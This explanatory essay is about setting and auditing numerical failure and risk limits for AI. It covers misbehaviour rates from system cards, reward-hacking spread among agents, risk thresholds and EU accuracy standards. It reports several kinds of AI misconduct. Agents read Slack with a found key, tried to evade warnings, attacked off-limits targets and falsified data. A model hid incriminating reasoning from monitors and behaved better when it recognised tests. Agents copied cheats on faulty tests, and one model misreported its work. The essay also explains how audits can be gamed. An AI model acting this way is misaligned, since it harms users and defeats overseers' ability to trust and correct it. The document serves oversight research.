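Correcting a language model is harder than correcting a credit file, because there may be no single stored entry to change. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, only block it, and that blocking it would also block other information about the person.

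## Misbehaviour by AI systems

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It can do more damage than a chatbot that gives the wrong birthday. It may buy something nobody asked for, delete files without permission, or cheat on a task and report success. Such actions count as misbehaviour if the developer or the user did not authorise or want them.

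Most misbehaviour happens often enough to measure and does limited harm each time. An agent that exceeds its permissions in one task in a thousand harms one user at a time, and those harms add up much as wrong SNAP payments do, so a limit on the rate makes sense. Such a limit is of little use against catastrophic misbehaviour, like an AI system sabotaging a power grid or escaping its developer's control. One case could be too many, and there is no record of past catastrophes to calculate a rate from. Companies therefore try to limit the estimated risk of a catastrophe, or to restrict models capable of causing one.

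### Misbehaviour rates published in 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published the model's misbehaviour rates alongside those of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the largest test, which replayed 54,218 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Researchers had each model redo only the last turn of each conversation, while another AI model imitated the tools' responses. A monitoring model graded any misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system.

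GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3, or one per 1,600 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, or one per 740. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

| Test | What counts as misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
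|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed coding tasks | Level 3 or above | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Replayed coding tasks | Levels 1 and 2 | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| Office and browser tasks with ambiguous instructions | Unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same tasks, with a policy on when to ask the user | The same outcomes | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Tasks blocked by a warning | Trying to get round the warning | 64% | 19% |
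| Extremely hard hacking problems | Attacking an off-limits service | 55.4% | 0% |
| Simulated research on AI welfare | Falsifying data | 36% | 0.17% |

OpenAI ran all of these tests except the last, which Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, ran. GPT-6 Astra did better in every row, but its rate ranges from zero to 19 per cent across the tests. A limit of 1 per cent would therefore mean little unless the test and level of severity were also specified. OpenAI designed many of the tests to provoke misbehaviour and warns that their rates do not apply to ordinary use. The replayed tasks are more realistic, but they represent the work of OpenAI's own staff.

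Even a very low rate can produce many incidents. If a company's agents completed 100,000 tasks a day at Astra's level 3 rate, they would commit about 63 serious violations a day.

A small change in a test's instructions can also greatly change the result. The British government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment that appeared to have internet access. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The same model could therefore pass or fail a 1 per cent limit depending on the tester's instructions.

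Such attacks have also happened outside simulations. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 122 runs of a single cybersecurity challenge. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, so the overall rate of 8 per cent of runs does not describe any particular model.

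### What the monitor misses

For the replayed tasks, the monitoring model judged misbehaviour from each model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before acting. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, so some of the fall in flags may reflect weaker detection. If the monitor caught 80 per cent of Sol's serious violations but only 40 per cent of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, which is almost no improvement.

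OpenAI has not shown that detection fell by nearly that much in ordinary work. Most of its evidence of evasion comes from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid the monitor. Tests for a specific action, such as an unauthorised purchase, depend less on the model's written reasoning and also show a large improvement. Still, a regulator who relied on flags would need to plant known violations regularly and measure how many the monitor caught, much as federal agencies send disguised samples to drug-testing laboratories.

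Apollo concluded that the low rate it found was not substantial evidence either way, because its testing period was short and Astra often wrote that it was being tested.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Many of these tests involve one agent working alone, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how agents influence one another in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade code tailored to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by deliberately writing code that returned the wrong answer.

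In most experiments the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling teams that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

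Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

When AI agents copy one another's cheating, their errors are no longer independent. If 16 agents each have a 7 per cent chance of cheating independently, about one will cheat on average, and the chance that ten or more will is about 1 in 70 million. Now suppose each agent starts with the same 7 per cent chance, but 94 per cent of the others copy any accepted cheat. The chance that at least one agent cheats at the start is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69 per cent, so on average about two-thirds of the team end up cheating. A developer who tested agents one at a time would underestimate the rate of cheating nearly tenfold.

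Testing agents in teams can also reduce the effective sample size. If 20 teams of 16 agents complete a test without cheating, and all 320 agents act independently, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the proportion of agents that cheat. If agents in a team tend to cheat together, it is safer to count each team as one trial, which gives an upper bound of 15 per cent of teams.

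Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw one in the record cheated too. Warnings worked better if they came early. When the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, a warning in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

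Vaid tested networks of 256 AI agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But cheating depended heavily on the task and the model. On a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The study therefore does not show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work.

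### Limiting risk or limiting capability

Catastrophes do not have a measurable error rate, so one alternative is a risk threshold, which limits probability multiplied by severity. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, the expected harm is ten deaths a year. A limit of one expected death a year would require safeguards that reduce the expected harm by at least 90 per cent.

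Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in its 2001 guidance, treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. For exactly 50 deaths, that is 0.01 expected deaths a year. At the same number of expected deaths, the limit for a catastrophe that killed a million people would be 1 in 100 million a year. HSE did not write its rule for AI, and no developer could currently show that a model meets such a limit.

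Multiplying probability by severity also gives the same result for one certain death and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths. A regulator who considers many deaths in one disaster worse than the same number of separate deaths would need stricter limits for large disasters.

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. OpenAI rates a model's cybersecurity ability as "Critical" if, given suitable tools, it can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and devise attacks on them without step-by-step human guidance. Testers can look for this ability directly, without guessing how many people will misuse it. But the risk also depends on who has access, how well the safeguards work and whether the model tends to act without permission.

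Crossing a capability threshold usually triggers extra safeguards rather than a ban. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI thus acted before it had proof that the model was dangerous. It released Astra on 3 September, after concluding that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the extra protections, including stricter isolation, encryption of the model's files and monitoring of its full activity.

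### The arguments over numbers

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They consider risk thresholds more principled, because these directly define how much risk is too much, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to define acceptable risk.

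In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed specific thresholds for risks in eight categories, including deception and model autonomy. They argued for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", because the data are limited and the aim is to prevent intolerable harm rather than respond to it.

Another argument for numerical limits is that every company accepts some risk anyway. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that a company that states no tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't easily scrutinise an implicit tolerance. A stated limit also makes it obvious when a company weakens its standards.

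The main argument against numerical limits is that the data are weak. Aviation engineers can apply a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours partly because they have long records of how parts fail. An estimate of AI risk may instead multiply several guesses. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, and experts give each a 10 per cent chance if the previous ones have happened. The combined probability is 1 in 10,000. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the true probability could be anywhere from 1 in 810,000 to 1 in 123. Regulators therefore cannot tell from the estimate whether the model meets a limit of 1 in 10,000.

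A numerical risk limit can also hide value judgements, such as how to weigh deaths against economic damage, whether a model's benefits justify more risk, and whether people outside the company's home country count equally. But a word such as "acceptable" hides the same judgements and is harder to challenge. A number is therefore useful for stating a company's target, even while the estimates are too uncertain for a simple pass-or-fail test.

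### What companies have promised

After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies published safety frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent.

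Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Most companies said they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry.

A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group would score 51 per cent overall, but only 28 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk. This suggests that the numbers are missing partly because the methods are immature. Immature methods don't excuse weak oversight, though, because the same company would score 75 per cent on oversight, while the median company scored 20 per cent.

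These scores depend on the judgement of SaferAI's assessors and on a benchmark that SaferAI developed. They measure written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore in practice. Companies have revised some thresholds since the assessment, as Anthropic did for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

The law increasingly relies on AI developers' own frameworks. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating theirs, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The rule gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because a precise limit is easier to breach.

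The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more specific. Signatories must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. For each severe risk they identify, they must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, and may also use its tendencies to misbehave or estimates of risk. They must include a safety margin and justify why the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also estimate probability and severity, but may do so in words. Companies choose their own tiers, and the Code sets no common maximum probability of catastrophe.

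### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026): it was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

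These are frequent, bounded forms of misbehaviour, and OpenAI measures them as rates. Yet its public explanation was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI does not appear to have published the rate at which a model fails. Jain's account suggests that it compared the model with the previous one rather than with a human.

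Requiring each new model to do at least as well as the previous one prevents backsliding. It also lets the developer use the same tests for both models, which avoids some of the problems of interpreting an absolute rate. But the result depends on how good the previous model was. OpenAI released both GPT-6 Astra, which produced unwanted outcomes in 3.4 per cent of the office tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 18.8 per cent. A new model with a rate of 6 per cent would fail if compared with Astra but pass if compared with Sol. A poor rate can also remain acceptable indefinitely, because each model only has to match the last.

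The decision shows that a company may enforce a standard without a published number, even at a commercial cost. But outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to passing, or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard under more pressure from competitors.

OpenAI had also tightened its rules for training. Earlier in the summer, while attempting difficult hacking problems, its models had misbehaved in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring and to strengthen its alignment thresholds. It held back some larger training runs for longer. The harm occurred before the company offered the model to customers, so a limit that applied only at release would not have covered it.

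### When is risk "low"?

In August 2026, Anthropic considered its safeguards solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from the same month argues that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model has aims its developer did not intend. Its supporting claims include that severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it has.

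In ordinary English, "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" are loose enough that readers could convert them into very different risks. Suppose that a badly misaligned model would cause a catastrophe unless safeguards stopped it. If "very unlikely" means a 2 per cent chance that the model is badly misaligned, and "somewhat likely" means a 60 per cent chance that the safeguards would work, the remaining risk is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent. If the phrases mean 0.1 per cent and 80 per cent, the remaining risk is 0.02 per cent, 40 times lower.

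Describing risk in words also makes changes hard to follow. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the comparable risk "very low, but not fully negligible". A change from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the process.

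METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR asked whether "low" was the most plausible description and, separately, how much confidence the evidence justified, without applying a numerical limit.

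The two answers resemble an estimate and its upper confidence bound. IDx-DR's estimated sensitivity met its goal, although the trial could not rule out a true value below it. Similarly, a model's risk may be low, and probably is, while the evidence cannot rule out a much higher risk. If a system can cause only bounded harm, a regulator might accept the estimate and monitor the results. If it could cause a catastrophe, the upper bound matters more because there may be no chance to correct a mistake.

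METR's reasoning also means that the conclusion could soon stop being true. If the risk is low mainly because today's models are not capable enough, each more capable model needs a new assessment, and its predecessor's good record is only weak evidence about how the new model will behave.

Evaluators can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI systems could speed up AI research. METR had a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

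## Setting, testing and auditing a numerical limit for AI

METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic itself wrote. The European Union's AI Act sets a legal standard for AI used in fields such as credit, education and policing, but it doesn't give a number. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. To turn that into a numerical limit, someone has to decide what counts as an error, choose the figure and design a test that a poor system is unlikely to pass.

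### Four choices inside one phrase

The Act uses "accuracy" broadly, to mean how well a system performs its intended task. Developers must document and justify the measures they used, and give the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups of people. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices that this leaves to the developer, using the example of software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

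The developer has to pick a measure. One skin cancer app has a claimed accuracy of 99.8 per cent. If 2 in 1,000 moles are melanomas, a program that labels every mole harmless is also 99.8 per cent accurate, though it misses every melanoma.

It then has to decide whether to combine several measures into one. The popular F1 score combines recall (the share of cancers found) with precision (the share of alarms that are right):

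F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A program that finds 90 per cent of cancers, with 30 per cent of its alarms correct, has an F1 score of 0.45, the same as one that finds 30 per cent of cancers with 90 per cent of its alarms correct. Reporting the two measures separately shows the difference, but each then needs its own limit.

The score also depends on the choice of test data. A test set can match the population on sex, age and ethnicity separately and still include almost no older black women. If photographs of the same patient appear in both the training and test data, the score may be a poor guide to how the software handles new patients.

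Finally, the developer sets the pass mark. Software that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while software that adds a check to a family doctor visit could be useful with a lower score. The developer also has to decide whether the whole confidence interval must clear the mark or only the estimate. For IDx-DR, this choice made a difference of about ten percentage points.

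Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that no uniform threshold could work across all high-risk uses. That seems right, given how much the uses differ, but it does not rule out a limit for one task in one setting, such as the one the EU already has for first-line HIV tests.

### Unfinished standards and a later deadline

The Act relies on technical standards for the detail. A company that follows an officially recognised ("harmonised") standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC planned to cover accuracy in the draft prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness", whose comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS, Serbia's standards body.

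DIN, Germany's standards body, opened a project for a separate Part 4, "Accuracy", on 4 August 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN's catalogue still lists Part 2 under its old title, with a draft dated January 2027, but the summary now describes a standard on transparency. The accuracy standard will contain requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Because it will cover both exam marking and cancer detection, it can hardly set an error rate for either. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to select, measure and document accuracy, and to let developers decide what level is acceptable.

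Other standards are further along. In October 2026 the Commission officially recognised a standard on quality management, the first for high-risk AI (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). The public enquiry on a draft standard for risk management ran until 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). Later that month the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters here because whoever drafts a standard may in effect decide how much error the public has to accept.

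The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for other high-risk systems, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only delayed the Act's excessive demands.

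### "As far as possible" or "reasonable"?

Article 9 of the Act requires developers to reduce risk, so they need to know how much reduction is enough. Under the Commission's 2021 draft, they had to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable because developers can always add another safeguard.

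In 2010 the European Commission objected to a medical device standard that let manufacturers weigh costs when reducing risk, and the standards body then clarified that there was no "room for economic considerations". Manufacturers continued to consider costs, and some consultants advised them to keep the calculations in a separate document.

The European Parliament wanted developers to judge risks "reasonably" and weigh safeguards against a system's benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred this approach because it makes the trade-offs explicit. As a compromise, they suggested Britain's ALARP test, which excuses a company only from safeguards whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. They acknowledged that commercial developers would be tempted to resolve doubts in favour of lower costs, so they wanted regulators and affected people to have a say.

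The final Act requires developers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", but only those they can reasonably mitigate through design or by giving users technical information. It does not specify how much money they must spend, and neither would a numerical limit. A system that fails in 0.9 per cent of cases meets a limit of 1 per cent, even if a cheap fix would halve its failures.

### Fix the number, then test it

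*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes separating the value judgement from the measurement. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure probability for a particular use and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. A statistical test would then put an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass only if that bound was within the limit. Anyone could repeat the test against the same published figures.

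Levy and Perl compare setting a numerical limit for AI to choosing a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. They want the figures to be settled through public deliberation, which they say no major jurisdiction has yet begun.

The RoMA test measures how often small disturbances would make a neural network give a wrong answer. The network might, for example, have to recognise pedestrians for a car's emergency brake.

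1. The tester takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes, say, 1,000 slightly altered copies, with added glare or noise.
2. The network gives every possible answer a confidence score for each copy. The tester records the highest score that any wrong answer received.
3. The tester checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they don't, a mathematical transformation may bring them into that shape.
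4. From the curve, the tester calculates how often a wrong answer's score would cross a chosen danger level.

If the recorded scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a danger level of 0.50 is six standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, about one value in a billion lies that far above it. The tester can estimate a failure rate of one in a billion from 1,000 copies without seeing a failure. A companion tool, gRoMA, repeats the procedure for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

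The method needs far fewer samples than ordinary counting, but this advantage depends entirely on the shape of the curve. Suppose one altered image in a million, perhaps with glare at an unusual angle, fools the network completely. A sample of 1,000 would miss it 99.9 per cent of the time, and the estimate could be a thousand times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the test could falsely certify an unsafe system in this way.

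They also report that language models often fail the bell-curve check when the tester adds random typing errors. The tester can then either narrow the conditions until the scores fit the curve or try every possible variation, which is impractical for large models. Narrowing the conditions makes the mathematics valid again, but the certificate covers fewer of the situations that users will meet.

RoMA's estimates have been close to the exact answer where researchers could calculate it. In one test with typing errors, it estimated that the model would withstand 94.44 per cent of them, and the true figure was 94.61 per cent. That difference of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for testing a limit of a few per cent, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

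The margin for sampling error causes trouble at such low limits too. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a very cautious formula. To keep the error of the average below t with 99 per cent confidence, the tester needs

n = ln(100) / (2t²)

images. A margin of one percentage point takes about 23,000 images. A margin of one in a billion takes 2.3 × 10¹⁸, or about 73,000 years of work at a million images a second. Levy and Perl use aviation's figure of one in a billion per hour in their emergency-braking example, but the example is only an illustration, and they did not certify a real system.

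A larger sample would not fill the certificate's other gaps. The certificate excludes deliberate attacks, following aviation rules that treat failures as random, and it does not apply to conditions outside the agreed range. It also leaves out ordinary mistakes, because the tester starts from images that the network got right. A network could therefore miss 3 per cent of pedestrians in undisturbed images and still do well on the test.

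### A 1 per cent limit, worked through

For limits near 1 per cent, an auditor can run random cases with known answers and count the failures. If the auditor allows no failures and wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, the rule of three gives a test of about 300 cases. The exact figure is 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5 per cent. But a system that fails 0.5 per cent of the time, half the limit, would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing (0.995²⁹⁹). The auditor can give good systems a better chance by testing more cases and allowing a few failures.

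| Cases tested | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 1,049 | 5 | over 99% | 57% | 5% |
| 1,693 | 10 | over 99% | 77% | 5% |

If each case takes ten minutes to check, the smallest test needs about 50 hours and the largest about 280. A regulator could let the developer choose the size of the test and pay for it, as long as the developer commits to a size before the test begins. Otherwise the developer could keep adding cases and stop when the results happened to look good. The Basel test handles the same uncertainty by putting doubtful results in an amber zone.

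### Flattering questions and recognisable tests

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, examines how a company could get a certificate that its system does not deserve. The results are mathematical proofs and simulations with invented data, so they show how each problem works but not how common it is.

The easiest way to cheat an audit is to misdescribe the conditions of use. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent, and a benefits chatbot fails on 0.5 per cent of simple questions and 5 per cent of complicated ones. If a fifth of real questions are complicated, it fails 1.4 per cent of the time. But if the company tells the auditor that only a twentieth are complicated, the chatbot will fail on about 0.7 per cent of the test questions and pass.

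deVadoss would compare the declared mix with the questions that actually arrive and charge a penalty based on the square of the difference. Suppose the certificate is worth €1 million and the penalty weight is ten times that. Declaring a twentieth instead of a fifth would then cost an extra

€10 million × (0.15² + 0.15²) = €450,000

on average. Understating the share by a single percentage point would cost only €2,000, so small lies may still pay. deVadoss proved that no finite penalty of this kind can generally prevent them, but small lies also hide little. In simulations, companies whose systems were over the limit obtained a certificate 46 per cent of the time without a penalty and 0.2 per cent with one of this weight.

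A system may also behave better when it recognises a test, which is one reason Apollo could conclude little from its tests of GPT-6 Astra. deVadoss calculated the effect on an audit of 400 cases, for a system that fails 6 per cent of the time when the limit is 5 per cent. If the system recognises none of the test cases, it has a 0.2 per cent chance of passing. If it fails 60 per cent less often on cases it recognises, the chance rises to 9 per cent when it recognises half of them and 74 per cent when it recognises them all.

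The proposed remedy is to audit a sealed sample of real use. Before a month's cases arrive, the auditor picks case numbers at random and publishes a cryptographically locked record of them, which nobody else can read and the auditor can't alter. After the system has handled every case as usual, the auditor unlocks the record and experts check the chosen cases. The system can't perform better only on audited cases, because nothing distinguishes them when it acts. The same sample can show whether an evaluator who had vouched for the system estimated its failure rate correctly.

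Sealed sampling requires decisions whose correctness someone can check afterwards. An official can establish the right welfare payment, for example, but nobody learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. The people who check the cases must also be independent, as the biased state reviews of SNAP payments showed.

### Retests and updates

A system exactly at the 1 per cent limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 299-case test. If the company may take the test 14 times, its chance of passing at least once is 51 per cent.

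A regulator could halve the permitted chance of a false pass at each attempt, so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent. The first attempt would then require 368 failure-free cases and the tenth 988, so the test would soon become too hard even for good systems. A more generous rule would restore some of the allowance after each pass. deVadoss simulated 24 successive certifications in which about 30 per cent of the systems were exactly at the limit and should have failed.

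| Rule for repeated tests | Acceptable systems certified | Sequences with at least one undeserved certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Same test every time | 94% | 23% |
| Halve the allowance each time | 21% | 1% |
| Earn back allowance by passing | 92% | 34% |

The earn-back rule did slightly worse than plain repetition on both counts. Its advantage is that it mathematically guarantees a limit on roughly the proportion of certificates that are undeserved, even if most of the systems tested are bad. deVadoss would give each company a single allowance to divide among its products, so that it couldn't get fresh allowances by splitting one product into several.

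Updates are a legitimate reason to retest. Under deVadoss's scheme, a certificate covers one frozen configuration, including the model version, instructions, tools and memory, and any change invalidates the certificate. The AI Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", but smaller changes can matter a great deal. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an advisory chatbot that looked up answers in a collection of 84,000 documents. Over six weeks, its operators rebuilt the collection three times without changing the model. The share of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent, and nobody reassessed the system.

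The operators were checking only 50 of the system's 12,000 answers a day. Even if all 50 were right, the true error rate could still be almost 6 per cent. A week of samples without an error would lower that upper limit to below 1 per cent, so occasional checks are useful if someone adds up the results. Paul and Nandy propose triggering a new check automatically whenever the document collection changes.

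They would also have the company declare its pass mark in advance. The company would subtract a stated tolerance from its documented performance and use the result unless an outside minimum was higher. If a system had resisted 97 per cent of test attacks and the tolerance was two percentage points, the mark would be 95 per cent, or 96 if that was the outside minimum. An auditor could then see where the figure came from and dispute it, though the method does not ensure that the figure is right.

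Continuous monitoring detects large increases in the failure rate much sooner than small ones. In deVadoss's simulations, an alarm sounded after an average of 55 cases when the failure rate jumped from 2 to 20 per cent. When the rate rose to 8 per cent, the alarm sounded within 1,000 cases less than half the time.

An alarm need not mean switching the system off, because replacing it with staff may cost more than the harm avoided. Suppose the AI now fails in 8 per cent of cases and staff would fail in 1 per cent. Handing the work to staff would avoid seven failures per 100 cases. If each failure does £100 of harm, the change is worthwhile only if staff cost less than £7 more per case than the AI. A regulator that counted only failures would favour staff regardless of the extra cost.

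### The cost of protecting small groups

An average can hide a group that the system serves badly. In one of deVadoss's examples, the limit is a 5 per cent failure rate. The system fails 15 per cent of the time for a group that makes up 1 per cent of users, and 2 per cent of the time for everyone else, so its overall rate is 2.1 per cent. It would pass an audit of 400 random cases 85 per cent of the time, and an audit of 1,600 almost every time. The system is more likely to pass the larger audit because its overall rate is within the limit.

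To guarantee the 1 per cent limit for a particular group, an auditor needs 299 cases from that group with no failures. If the group makes up 1 per cent of users, an auditor who samples users at random would have to draw about 29,900 to find that many. For a group of 5 per cent, the total would be about 5,980. The audit takes much less work if the auditor can identify members of the group before checking any answers. An agency that records claimants' ages can select 299 older claimants directly, but it can't select claimants by disability or ethnicity unless it records those too.

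Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, studies the more demanding question of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right. Calibration matters wherever people use the confidence score to decide which answers to check.

Calibration is harder to measure than the plain error rate, because the auditor has to compare confidence with accuracy at many different levels of confidence. To halve the uncertainty about an error rate, an auditor needs four times as many random cases. For calibration, Wang proved that it takes about eight times as many. The number of cases needed to measure calibration error to within a margin d is roughly

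m ≈ L × e / d³,

where e is the model's error rate and L describes how sharply its calibration can change from one confidence level to the next. With L = 1 and a margin of half the error rate, a model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time needs about 800 cases, and one that is wrong 1 per cent of the time needs about 80,000. Better models are therefore harder to audit in this respect. An auditor who can choose cases according to the model's confidence needs far fewer.

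Wang argues that the available data may be too scarce for European regulation. The example assumes ten demographic groups, the smallest with 5 per cent of patients, an error rate of 5 per cent and a margin of two percentage points. Each group then needs 6,250 cases. Wang divides this by 5 per cent to get 125,000 patients, then multiplies by ten to get 1.25 million, while three collections of chest X-rays contain about 700,000 labelled images. Multiplying by ten looks unnecessary, because one random sample of 125,000 patients would include about 6,250 from the smallest group and more from each of the others. Guarding against chance errors across ten groups would increase the total somewhat. The AI Act also does not require a margin of two percentage points.

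Wang also proves that an AI judge given only the questions and another model's answers can't certify that model's calibration. The same answers and confidence scores can come from a well-calibrated model or a badly calibrated one, depending on which answers are true, so no analysis can rule out bad calibration without reference answers. An AI judge that consults reliable records can still help. Wang supports the theory with simulations and with tests of six language models on five sets of exam-style questions, but not with audits of systems in use.

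### Who could audit, and with what access

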